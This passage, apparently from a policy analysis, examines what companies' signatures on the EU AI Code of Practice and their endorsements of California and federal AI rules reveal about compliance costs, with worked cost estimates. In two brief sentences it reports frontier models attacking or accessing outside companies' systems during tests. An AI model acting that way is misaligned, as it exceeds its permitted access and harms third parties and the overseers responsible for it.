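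It may not have cost them much, though. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, lists two exemptions. One covers models about as safe as a model the company has already assessed, and the other covers companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. If the industry paper was right that such evaluators are scarce, companies may be able to use the second exemption often.

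The same paper contains smaller complaints that are more useful than a complaint about "overreach" because they name specific duties whose cost an analyst can estimate. Companies would have had to send the AI Office forecasts of a model's capabilities and risks four weeks after first notifying it about the model, often before training had finished. They would also have had to report "near-misses" as well as confirmed incidents, and evaluate models in languages they didn't claim to support.

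The last round of changes happened out of public view. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained in June that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access. After the Code was published on 10 July, a group of European legislators alleged that last-minute changes had weakened its provisions on risk assessment and reduced what companies had to make public. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, still called the Code too prescriptive, but Andrews reports that the association thought the drafters had streamlined the safety measures and made parts of the copyright chapter worse.

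### Meta, Google and the companies that wanted a delay

Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed too. The total is weaker evidence about safety rules than it looks, because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A telecoms company such as Fastweb presumably takes on only the transparency and copyright chapters when it signs.

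Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint fits the inequality well. If the Code requires more than the law does, a company can save money by complying with the law alone, so C is larger than A. This could be true whether the law costs Meta a great deal or almost nothing.

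Kaplan also said that the EU's overreach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't support this claim about the level of cost, because the company has to obey the Act anyway. Meta may also have wanted to avoid endorsing rules it was still trying to change. Such a motive makes B negative, and a company with a negative B could refuse a code even if signing were cheaper than the alternative.

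Refusing was also easy to reverse. The Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so a company could stay out for a year and see how the AI Office treated signatories before joining. If following the Code cost €4 million a year and staying out for the first year cost €1 million, a company would save €3 million by waiting, even if it intended to sign later.

Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Only the complaint about approvals looks like an objection to safety rules. Even with these problems, Google evidently expected signing to cost less than not signing. Its doubts earlier in the year were part of a negotiation, so the July decision is better evidence of the code's cost than those doubts are.

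Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral asked for a two-year delay to the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused to "stop the clock", according to King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025). A request for delay can reveal something about the total cost of compliance that a signing decision can't, because a delay would have postponed the duty to comply whether a company signed the code or complied another way. If the cheaper route costs a company €6 million a year, a two-year delay saves it €12 million.

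Mistral's request for the delay is consistent with its decision to sign the Code. It wanted to postpone the cost of complying with the law, and when it couldn't, it chose the way of complying that it expected to be cheaper. Its request is some evidence that compliance costs it money, though it could ask without spending anything. The requests from Airbus and BNP Paribas are weaker evidence about developers' costs, because an aircraft maker and a bank mostly use other companies' models. They probably had different worries, such as whether they would still be able to buy the newest models.

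### What xAI's split decision shows

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter and neither of the others. It therefore has to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". No other company has given outsiders a chance to look at the chapters separately.

The inequality applies to each part of the Code separately. xAI's choice suggests that C − B was smaller than A for the safety chapter and larger than A for the other two. The safety chapter could still have cost more than the other two combined. Suppose it costs xAI €5 million through the Code and €6 million otherwise, while the other two together cost €3 million through the Code and €1 million otherwise. xAI would then sign only the safety chapter. If it had to accept or reject the whole Code, it would compare €8 million with €7 million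 and refuse, and observers might blame the safety rules.

The split is evidence against the idea that the safety chapter contained something so burdensome that every reluctant company would avoid it. It doesn't show whether xAI objected more to the copyright chapter or the transparency chapter, but lobbying over the drafts suggests copyright. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright", and the lobby group BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

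One company's decision is weak evidence for general claims about the chapters. xAI may have unusual training data, or lawyers who were unusually worried about disclosure. It may also have expected more goodwill from endorsing safety than from endorsing a documentation form. If so, a difference in B would explain the split just as well as a difference in cost.

Companies could sign the Code's chapters separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three, presumably because they found each worth signing or thought a partial signature would look bad. Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It signed none, so either it objected to more than copyright and transparency, or it preferred the political clarity of a complete refusal. Its refusal alone therefore doesn't prove that Europe's safety rules are expensive. We can say with some confidence that copyright was a major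 obstacle to signing, and that most of the companies the safety chapter was written for found it acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that these evaluations can include access to source code. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

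The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than the $1 million per violation that SB 53 allows. Signatories that break the law can also be fined, so a larger fine makes signing more attractive only if signing lowers the expected fine. If refusing to sign raises the chance of the maximum fine from 1% to 3%, the company with a €10 billion turnover would pay an extra €6 million on average.

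The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) One set of questions concerned safety, security, external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

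In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several Chinese companies she did not identify (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both American companies how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. Both had signed the whole Code, so signing doesn't protect a company from questions. Signing may still bring milder treatment, but these two companies are a poor test of that, because their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests and any regulator would have wanted to know more.

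Enforcement has not yet increased the number of signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight little-known organisations had left the list and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The page gives no reasons for the departures, and some of the eight may never have offered a general-purpose model. All the large signatories remained, xAI was still committed only to the safety chapter, and Meta had still not signed.

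Meta's absence in September is only slightly more informative than its refusal in 2025. Fines had become possible, which should have raised the cost of staying out, but the AI Office had sent its first requests barely two weeks earlier. A better test will come once the Office has finished examining a company that refused. If that company needs far more legal work than the signatories did and still stays out, it probably considers some part of the Code expensive or sees great political value in refusing.

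Companies that sign the same text can also plan to do different amounts of work, and a list of signatories doesn't show the difference. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to be careful, and the Commission couldn't yet compel access.

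An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Weak verification lowers the cost of signing. Suppose that following the safety chapter thoroughly would cost a company €12 million, doing just enough to pass weak checks would cost €5 million, and complying another way would cost €8 million. The company will sign if it expects weak checks and refuse if it expects thorough ones. Stricter enforcement could therefore reduce the number of signatories while making those that remain spend more on safety.

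## When companies support rules that bind them

Some companies go further than signing a voluntary code and ask governments to make safety rules compulsory. A company may support a rule that costs it a good deal if it expects something worth more in return, so its support does not show that the rule would cost it nothing.

### Five reasons to support a rule

| Why the company supports the rule | What the rule costs it | What an observer would expect to find |
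|---|---|---|
| The rule is cheap | Little | The company already does most of what the rule requires, or it came round after legislators removed the expensive clauses |
| The rule burdens competitors more | Possibly a lot | Small competitors have no exemption, or products already on sale get easier terms than new ones |
| The rule heads off something worse | Possibly a lot | Harsher or conflicting rules are likely, and the company asks for this one to replace them |
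| Support earns goodwill | Possibly a lot | The company publicises its support, often after a scandal, and is vague about details |
| The company thinks the danger is real | Possibly a lot | The company asks for duties that would slow it down, and spends money to get them |

Suppose a rule would add $50 million to a company's costs but remove a 30% chance of conflicting state laws that would cost it $200 million. The company would avoid an expected loss of $60 million, for an expected net gain of $10 million, so it should support the rule. It would still bear the $50 million cost, so its support wouldn't mean that the rule cost nothing.

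### How a burden can raise profits

A company may support a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, a strategy called raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant company and many small ones. If a rule makes production more expensive for the small companies, they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

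Suppose a rule adds $3 to what the small companies spend on each customer and $1 to what the dominant company spends. If the price rises by $2, the dominant company earns $1 more per customer. It can do this without bankrupting anyone, and without losing money first as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman added that a compulsory product standard might exclude competitors while being "virtually costless to the predator".

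Safety rules for AI often impose fixed costs, because testing a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. In the simplest case, a fixed cost helps the larger company only if it drives a competitor out of the market or keeps one from entering.

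Take two companies that sell similar models. The smaller one makes a profit of $15 million a year. If it closed, enough of its customers would switch to the larger company to raise that company's profit by $30 million. A new rule would cost each company the same fixed amount every year:

| Yearly cost to each company | What the smaller company does | Change in the larger company's profit | The larger company's position |
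|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Stays, and earns $5 million | −$10 million | Opposes the rule |
| $20 million | Closes | +$10 million | Supports the rule |
| $40 million | Closes | −$10 million | Opposes the rule |

The larger company would support a rule costing between $15 million and $30 million, even though it would have to pay that cost itself, and would oppose a cheaper one. Support therefore can't be used to rank rules by cost, even for a single company. A survey of compliance spending would also miss the $15 million a year that the smaller company loses by closing, because a closed company spends nothing on compliance.

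An exemption for small companies would reverse the result in the middle row. The smaller company would stay in business, and the larger one would be $20 million poorer. When a large company supports a rule, an analyst should therefore check early whether the rule exempts small competitors and whether the company wanted it to.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that profit from a rule often end up on the same side as people who support it on moral grounds. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of alcohol, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

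Yandle pointed out 16 years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, that the two groups want different things from the text of a rule. Campaigners may care most about the principle, while the companies care about details. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales, but they would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking. Similarly, the 1977 Clean Air Act forced new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal, which pleased both most environmental groups and the eastern producers of dirty coal.

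The tobacco industry is unusually well documented because lawsuits made many of its internal papers public. Philip Morris, the market leader, was among the companies that sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes, but in 2000 the company began lobbying for FDA regulation. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) describes research on the internal papers, which found that the company hoped to look responsible, divide public health groups and set itself apart from other tobacco companies. In the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

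Congress passed the law in 2009. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) list terms that suited Philip Morris. Products on the market by February 2007 did not need the approval required for new ones, which favours the company that already sells the most cigarettes. The law also stopped states from setting their own product standards and barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine.

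But the law did burden the companies. It required graphic warnings, restricted marketing to young people, charged the companies fees and let the FDA lower nicotine levels. Glantz and colleagues criticised the compromise, while many health professionals supported it. An analyst who knew only that Philip Morris supported the law could have concluded that it was weak. The text of the law suggests that the company accepted some real burdens in exchange for protection from newer products and stricter state laws.

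### Anthropic, SB 53 and Public First

Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The low cost of complying explains much of this, since the company already published a safety framework and reports on its models. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, shortly after legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other changes that lowered the bill's cost to companies, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. In December, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's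 *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic showed little sign of wanting to burden smaller companies. Legislators raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups. SB 53 could still have raised the costs of large competitors that tested or disclosed less. If, for example, the law added $500,000 to Anthropic's costs and $30 million to those of a competitor that had done no such work, Anthropic could benefit overall.

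Anthropic said it wanted "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A company would want this if it hoped to burden its competitors, or if it took safety seriously and feared that careless competitors would undercut it. The endorsement alone therefore doesn't show which motive a company has.

Anthropic may also have hoped to prevent conflicting laws. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that co-founder Jack Clark repeated this preference after Newsom signed SB 53. A moderate first state law can become a model for other states, as SB 53 did for New York's amended RAISE Act, although endorsing a state law also risks adding to the patchwork.

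Anthropic also used the endorsement to request changes that would have made the law more expensive for the company. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. These requests are only weak evidence that Anthropic believed the risk was real, because the bill was nearly finished and the company could ask for more with little chance of getting it.

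The $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First is harder to dismiss. A company that expected safety rules not to affect it would have little reason to spend so much on electing people who favour stricter ones. According to NDTV Profit, Public First helped elect to the US House of Representatives two politicians who wrote major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. They could write a single national law, but probably not a weak one. The donation shows that Anthropic had a strong interest in regulation, but not why. It may believe in the rules, expect them to hurt its competitors more, or want goodwill from the public, since two-thirds of voters think AI will do more harm than good.

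By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more than SB 53 contained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted outside experts to test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". A framework Anthropic published alongside the essay would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and let them publish their disagreements.

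Such a rule would be expensive for Anthropic. A failed test could delay its main product, and the government would decide when the company could release it. Anthropic might pass more easily than competitors with smaller safety teams, so the rule could still give it an advantage by raising their costs. But it would have to accept a large risk to its own revenue to gain that advantage.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

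OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to count a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI whatever California required beyond those agreements. Transformer quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". After Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law, "if implemented correctly", was a path toward harmonisation with the federal government.

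In a 9 September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compulsory national rules. He wanted common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, but only for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment to these proposals. Lehane's post mentions such an evaluation only as a step OpenAI had taken with its own Astra model, a practice the company could drop at any time.

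Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The statements from 2025 suggest that the company welcomed the law after it was enacted. Support for an enacted law mostly shows that a company has accepted it.

OpenAI is fairly open about wanting to prevent conflicting state laws. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework built on what the state laws have in common. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", which Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described as states helping to set a shared direction that leads to a national standard. His September post did not ask Congress to override state laws, and he urged states to keep acting until Congress acted. If OpenAI later made its support for a federal bill conditional on overriding state laws, that would be much stronger evidence that it mainly wants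 fewer rules.

Reputation may also have played a part. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the call came after models from OpenAI and other developers accessed outside systems during tests, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong reason to look responsible. But the same incidents would also have given it better reasons to worry, and Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. We can't distinguish these motives by timing alone.

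No one can say yet what the national rules would cost OpenAI. Lehane listed topics in his post but didn't say how long a test could delay a release or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. A shared standard for halting development could be the most expensive AI rule any government has adopted, or so loose that no company ever had to stop.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Both companies also backed two Californian bills on independent assessment. SB 813 creates a process for the state to recognise organisations qualified to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had endorsed the bills by the month before Newsom signed them, and that OpenAI endorsed them in the hours before he signed. The legislature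 had already passed them, so OpenAI's endorsement could have influenced only the governor.

The simplest explanation for this support is that the laws cost developers very little. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 "a voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors. Under an earlier version of SB 813, failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself have made anyone liable.

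Technology trade associations opposed that earlier version anyway. They may have worried that a later law could more easily require audits once the state had qualified auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably saw this too, but a supply of recognised auditors could even save money for companies that already expect compulsory audits. Lehane said that OpenAI would rather have the federal government require assessments, but that California could help establish how they should work.

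### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Gizmodo hints at it in its headline, and the libertarian magazine Reason has applied Yandle's phrase to AI in an article called "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism". SB 53 did have the kind of coalition Yandle described, since safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic all supported it.

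Some critics charge that large AI companies want rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic answers that SB 53 exempts startups. Lehane likewise wrote that federal rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents", and argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because the largest laboratories currently write their own rules.

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) offers a way to test whether a company supports a rule in order to profit from raising its competitors' costs. If the rule could not plausibly have that effect, that motive can be ruled out, although this doesn't prove that the rule serves the public. SB 53's large-developer duties don't apply to a startup with $20 million in revenue, so they are a poor way to raise its costs. A company that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on the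 full set of duties, but if these cost $2 million a year, they would amount to at most 0.4% of its revenue, which is unlikely to stop it from competing.

The charge may become more convincing if the details change. SB 813 provides for working groups in which interested parties help identify safety standards. Large developers could use these groups to promote standards that are built around their own methods and expensive for newcomers to follow. Glantz and colleagues worried about something similar when tobacco companies had seats on the FDA's advisory committee. Nobody has shown that this is happening in California, and the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

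Another version of the charge is that companies support weak rules to keep out strong ones. This fits OpenAI's conduct in 2025 rather well, but it fits less well in 2026, when Lehane said the company supported Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. It fits Anthropic even less, because Anthropic paid to elect candidates who wanted stricter rules and asked for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own releases.

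A rule can also be useful when its supporters are self-interested. Salop and colleagues note that a regulation can both benefit consumers and raise some producers' profits, and they found little firm evidence that such self-interest fully explained any law. Safety testing that prevents a disaster is just as useful if a company supported it because it also burdens a careless competitor. The capture charge is relevant here mainly as a reason not to treat the supporter's costs as typical.

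### What to do with a supporter

When a covered company supports a rule, the rule may cost every company very little, or it may cost the supporter much less than the others. Suppose one rule costs each of five developers $1 million. A second rule costs the supporter $5 million and the other four developers $50 million each, for a total of $205 million. The same company could endorse both rules in nearly identical letters.

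An analyst should therefore estimate the cost for each covered company separately, starting with those that have said nothing. Meta, for example, told KQED that SB 53 was "a positive step" only after the law had passed, which doesn't show whether the law cost it as little as it cost Anthropic. Comparing what Meta published before January 2026 with what it publishes now would show more.

The terms that a supporter requests help distinguish the two situations, especially if it requests them while legislators can still change the bill. A company that wants lower penalties and no audits is trying to keep the rule cheap for itself. One that wants easier terms for existing products, or objects to exempting small companies, probably expects its competitors to pay more. A company that requests a duty that could delay its own next model is willing to bear a real cost, although an analyst still has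 to ask whether the same duty would delay its competitors for longer.

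## Estimating compliance cost from a rule's text

Letters, signatures and endorsements can show which companies expect a rule to hurt them, but not how much it would cost them. A bottom-up estimate calculates that amount by pricing each duty in the rule. An analyst can make one without the companies' help, but has to guess most of the inputs.

### The procedure

1. List every duty in the rule and how often it applies: once, every year, or with every new model.
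2. Count the companies the rule covers, and the models too if some duties apply to each model.
3. Estimate the hours each duty takes, then multiply by an hourly wage and by the frequency.
4. Add the price of substantive measures such as tests, security and outside auditors.
5. Add delay: the number of weeks the rule would hold back a release, times what a week of sales is worth.
6. Add the penalties that a company trying to comply should still expect to pay.
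7. Subtract the cost of whatever the company would have done anyway.
8. Give the result as a range, and say which input changes it most.

Analysts can easily count too much in step 6. A company either obeys a duty or risks the penalty for ignoring it, so they shouldn't add the full cost of both. But a company that does its best to comply can still lose in court, so the estimate should still include a small expected penalty.

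Step 2 is harder than it looks, because legislators set thresholds in computing power while models keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by April 2025. It forecast that between 45 and 148 models would pass that level by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If a duty costs $20,000 per model, the total would rise from $40,000 for two models to about $1.6 million for 81, even if the rule stayed the same. The forecast counts models rather than companies, and it includes models that developers may never offer in the country that made the rule.

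### A reporting rule, worked through

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that consisted almost entirely of paperwork. It would have covered anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. The text in the Federal Register (2024) contains four main duties:

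- Every quarter, tell BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months.
- Answer BIS's questions within 30 days. They would cover training, security, who holds the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests.
- Correct incomplete answers within 14 days, and clarify unclear ones within seven.
- After reporting an activity, confirm in each of the next seven quarters that there is nothing new, if that is the case.

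BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It gave no wage or dollar cost. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it. At $100.61 an hour, a wage California officials have used for lawyers, that is about $33,500, or 0.03% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

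If BIS reached its total by multiplying a figure for one company by 15, then 333 hours is right however many companies report. If it estimated the total first, 333 is the lowest possible figure, because fewer companies might have to share the work:

| Companies sharing 5,000 hours | Hours each | Cost each | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $33,500 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $101,000 | 0.1% |
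| 1 | 5,000 | $503,000 | 0.5% |

Three trade groups objected to the 333-hour estimate on the same day in October 2024, though none offered its own figure. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, wrote that its members' experience also suggested the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had surveyed its members, agreed.

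The Chamber gave the best reason to expect a higher number. A company would have to coordinate the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customer demand, along with the lawyers who advise them. The technical experts' time is probably worth more than $100.61 an hour. If the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, at $300 an hour, each company would spend $1 million a year, which is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion one.

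All three groups asked for less frequent reports. If each quarterly report took a quarter of the 333 hours, reporting once a year instead would save a company 250 hours, or about $25,000. That is a small saving for three national trade associations to lobby for. They may have believed that the real hours were far higher, or they may have had another cost in mind. All of them worried about confidentiality, and SIIA pointed out that BIS wanted to collect sensitive answers by email. If there were one chance in a thousand of a leak that cost a company $100 million, an estimate based only on hours and wages would leave out an expected loss of $100,000, three times the cost of the 333 hours.

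Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites an outside estimate from Peko Wan, whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She put the burden at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company. At the lawyers' wage, that would pay for roughly three or four people working full time on the reports. Wan's company is unlikely to do a 10^26-operation training run, so she was presumably guessing too. Her higher figure is 0.8% of the cost of a $100 million run. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, but all of them are small for a frontier developer.

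### What a week of delay costs

Suppose a new model adds $10 billion a year to its developer's revenue. A rule that delays the model by one week would lose the company about $190 million in revenue, over 5,000 times the $33,500 that a year of BIS's paperwork would cost. For the largest developers, even a careful count of paperwork hours is therefore almost worthless unless the analyst also checks whether the rule delays anything.

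Under this assumption, a week can cost at most $190 million, and several things can reduce that figure. If a rule requires a three-week outside test but the company needs two weeks to prepare the launch anyway, the test adds only one week. The company also saves the cost of running the model for customers during that week. If that cost is 40% of revenue, the loss falls to $115 million. Some customers will buy a week later, and if this recovers half of the lost sales, the loss falls to about $58 million. It will be smaller still if competitors have to take the same test, because customers then have less reason to switch.

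A rule may delay a model only in some circumstances. The early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the ban had a 5% chance of delaying a given model by eight weeks, the expected delay would be 0.4 weeks, which would cost $77 million at the full rate. Nobody knows whether the right probability is 5%, 0.5% or 20%, so any estimate for such a clause should cover a very wide range.

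Many duties cause no delay. BIS's proposal did not require a company to wait for an answer before training or releasing a model, and SB 53 lets a developer publish the required report with the model. An analyst can therefore first identify the duties a company must finish before release, then estimate the cost of delay only for those.

Delay also changes which companies a rule hurts most. Fixed costs such as paperwork are a bigger burden for small developers, but the cost of delay rises with a model's revenue. A week's delay costs $1.9 million for a model that brings in $100 million a year and $190 million for one that brings in $10 billion.

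### California's automated-decision rules

Officials have made much more elaborate estimates for rules on ordinary business uses of AI. California's privacy regulator wanted businesses to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them, and to let them opt out. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost on the state's behalf in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

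They assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the changes for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours. At $91.14 an hour, each business would pay between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They didn't know how many businesses used such software, so they tried three shares of the 52,326 that California's privacy law covers:

| Share covered | Businesses | Cost at 240 hours | Cost at 360 hours |
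|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $286 million | $429 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $572 million | $858 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,145 million | $1,717 million |

The official figure of $835 million is the average of these results. The number of businesses affects the estimate most, because it varies by a factor of four and the hours only by half. The hours are also uncertain, because the economists based them on their own understanding of how far the new rules went beyond existing ones and on figures industry experts had given them for other parts of the package. They expected costs after the first year to be 15% to 30% of the first-year amount.

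The automated-decision rules were part of a larger package that also required cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues put the direct cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion in the first year. Using that figure in a model of the state's economy, they estimated that the package would initially reduce output by $50 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs, with the effects reversing in later years. Someone quoting "the cost" of these rules could therefore use either of two official figures that differ by a factor of 14.

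Business groups thought even the direct cost estimate of $3.5 billion was too low. According to a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), it covers only wages and payments to contractors and leaves out the effects of how customers and businesses react, for example if many people opt out and a company has to run a second process for them. This is a fair objection to a method that starts from hours of work.

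The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the package and announced its final approval in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (September 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the official ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, and attributes the drop to the narrower scope.

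But part of the drop came from a correction to the baseline, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The agency cut its estimate of the hours in a cybersecurity audit by 25% because it had removed some requirements. It also extended a 30% discount from some businesses to all of them, after realising that existing law already required businesses to have reasonable security. For a business that didn't get the discount at first and had an estimate of 100 hours, the lighter requirements reduce the estimate to 75 hours, and the correction reduces it to 52.5. Nearly half of the reduction comes from the correction, which didn't change what the business has to do.

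### Rinehart's recalculation

Rinehart thought the official figures for California were too low and recalculated them. He assumed every business covered by the privacy law would have to comply, and replaced the official wages with contractors' rates, such as $395 an hour for a web developer. He then added up ten years of costs, discounted at 2% a year. His totals for the automated-decision rules alone were as high as $210 billion.

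These totals appear to be ten times too high. On the official numbers, the rules cost $835 million in the first year and between $125 million and $250 million in each of the next nine. Discounted at 2%, that comes to between $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion, whereas Rinehart gives $18 billion to $28 billion. The official ten-year total for the entire package was less than $10 billion, and these rules made up only about a quarter of its first-year cost. His other totals are off by the same factor:

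| Assumptions | Rinehart's ten-year total | Total from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Official coverage and wages | $18–28 billion | $1.8–2.8 billion |
| Every business, official wages | $31–49 billion | $3.1–4.8 billion |
| Every business, contractors' rates | up to $210 billion | up to $21 billion |

Rinehart prefers the second row because, he argues, all covered businesses will eventually have to comply. But the official scenarios reflect uncertainty about how many businesses use this kind of software, and don't assume that anyone breaks the law. A business that doesn't use the software has nothing to do. His point about wages is stronger, since a small business with no programmers will have to hire one at market rates.

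Rinehart suggests that California's figures offer a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere. That may be reasonable for a state that copies the same provisions, but not for frontier rules. California's total is large because tens of thousands of businesses each bear a small cost. A frontier law covers perhaps a dozen companies, and $32,810 is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year. Dividing the $835 million among 15 frontier developers would give $56 million each, but that wouldn't be a valid estimate of their costs, because the $835 million is for building notices and opt-out forms. It excludes the costs that could matter to a frontier developer, such as delay and stronger security.

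### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart also tried a newer method. He told three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked how many hours they would need. For the first year, they gave these answers:

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated-decision rules | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| BIS's reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

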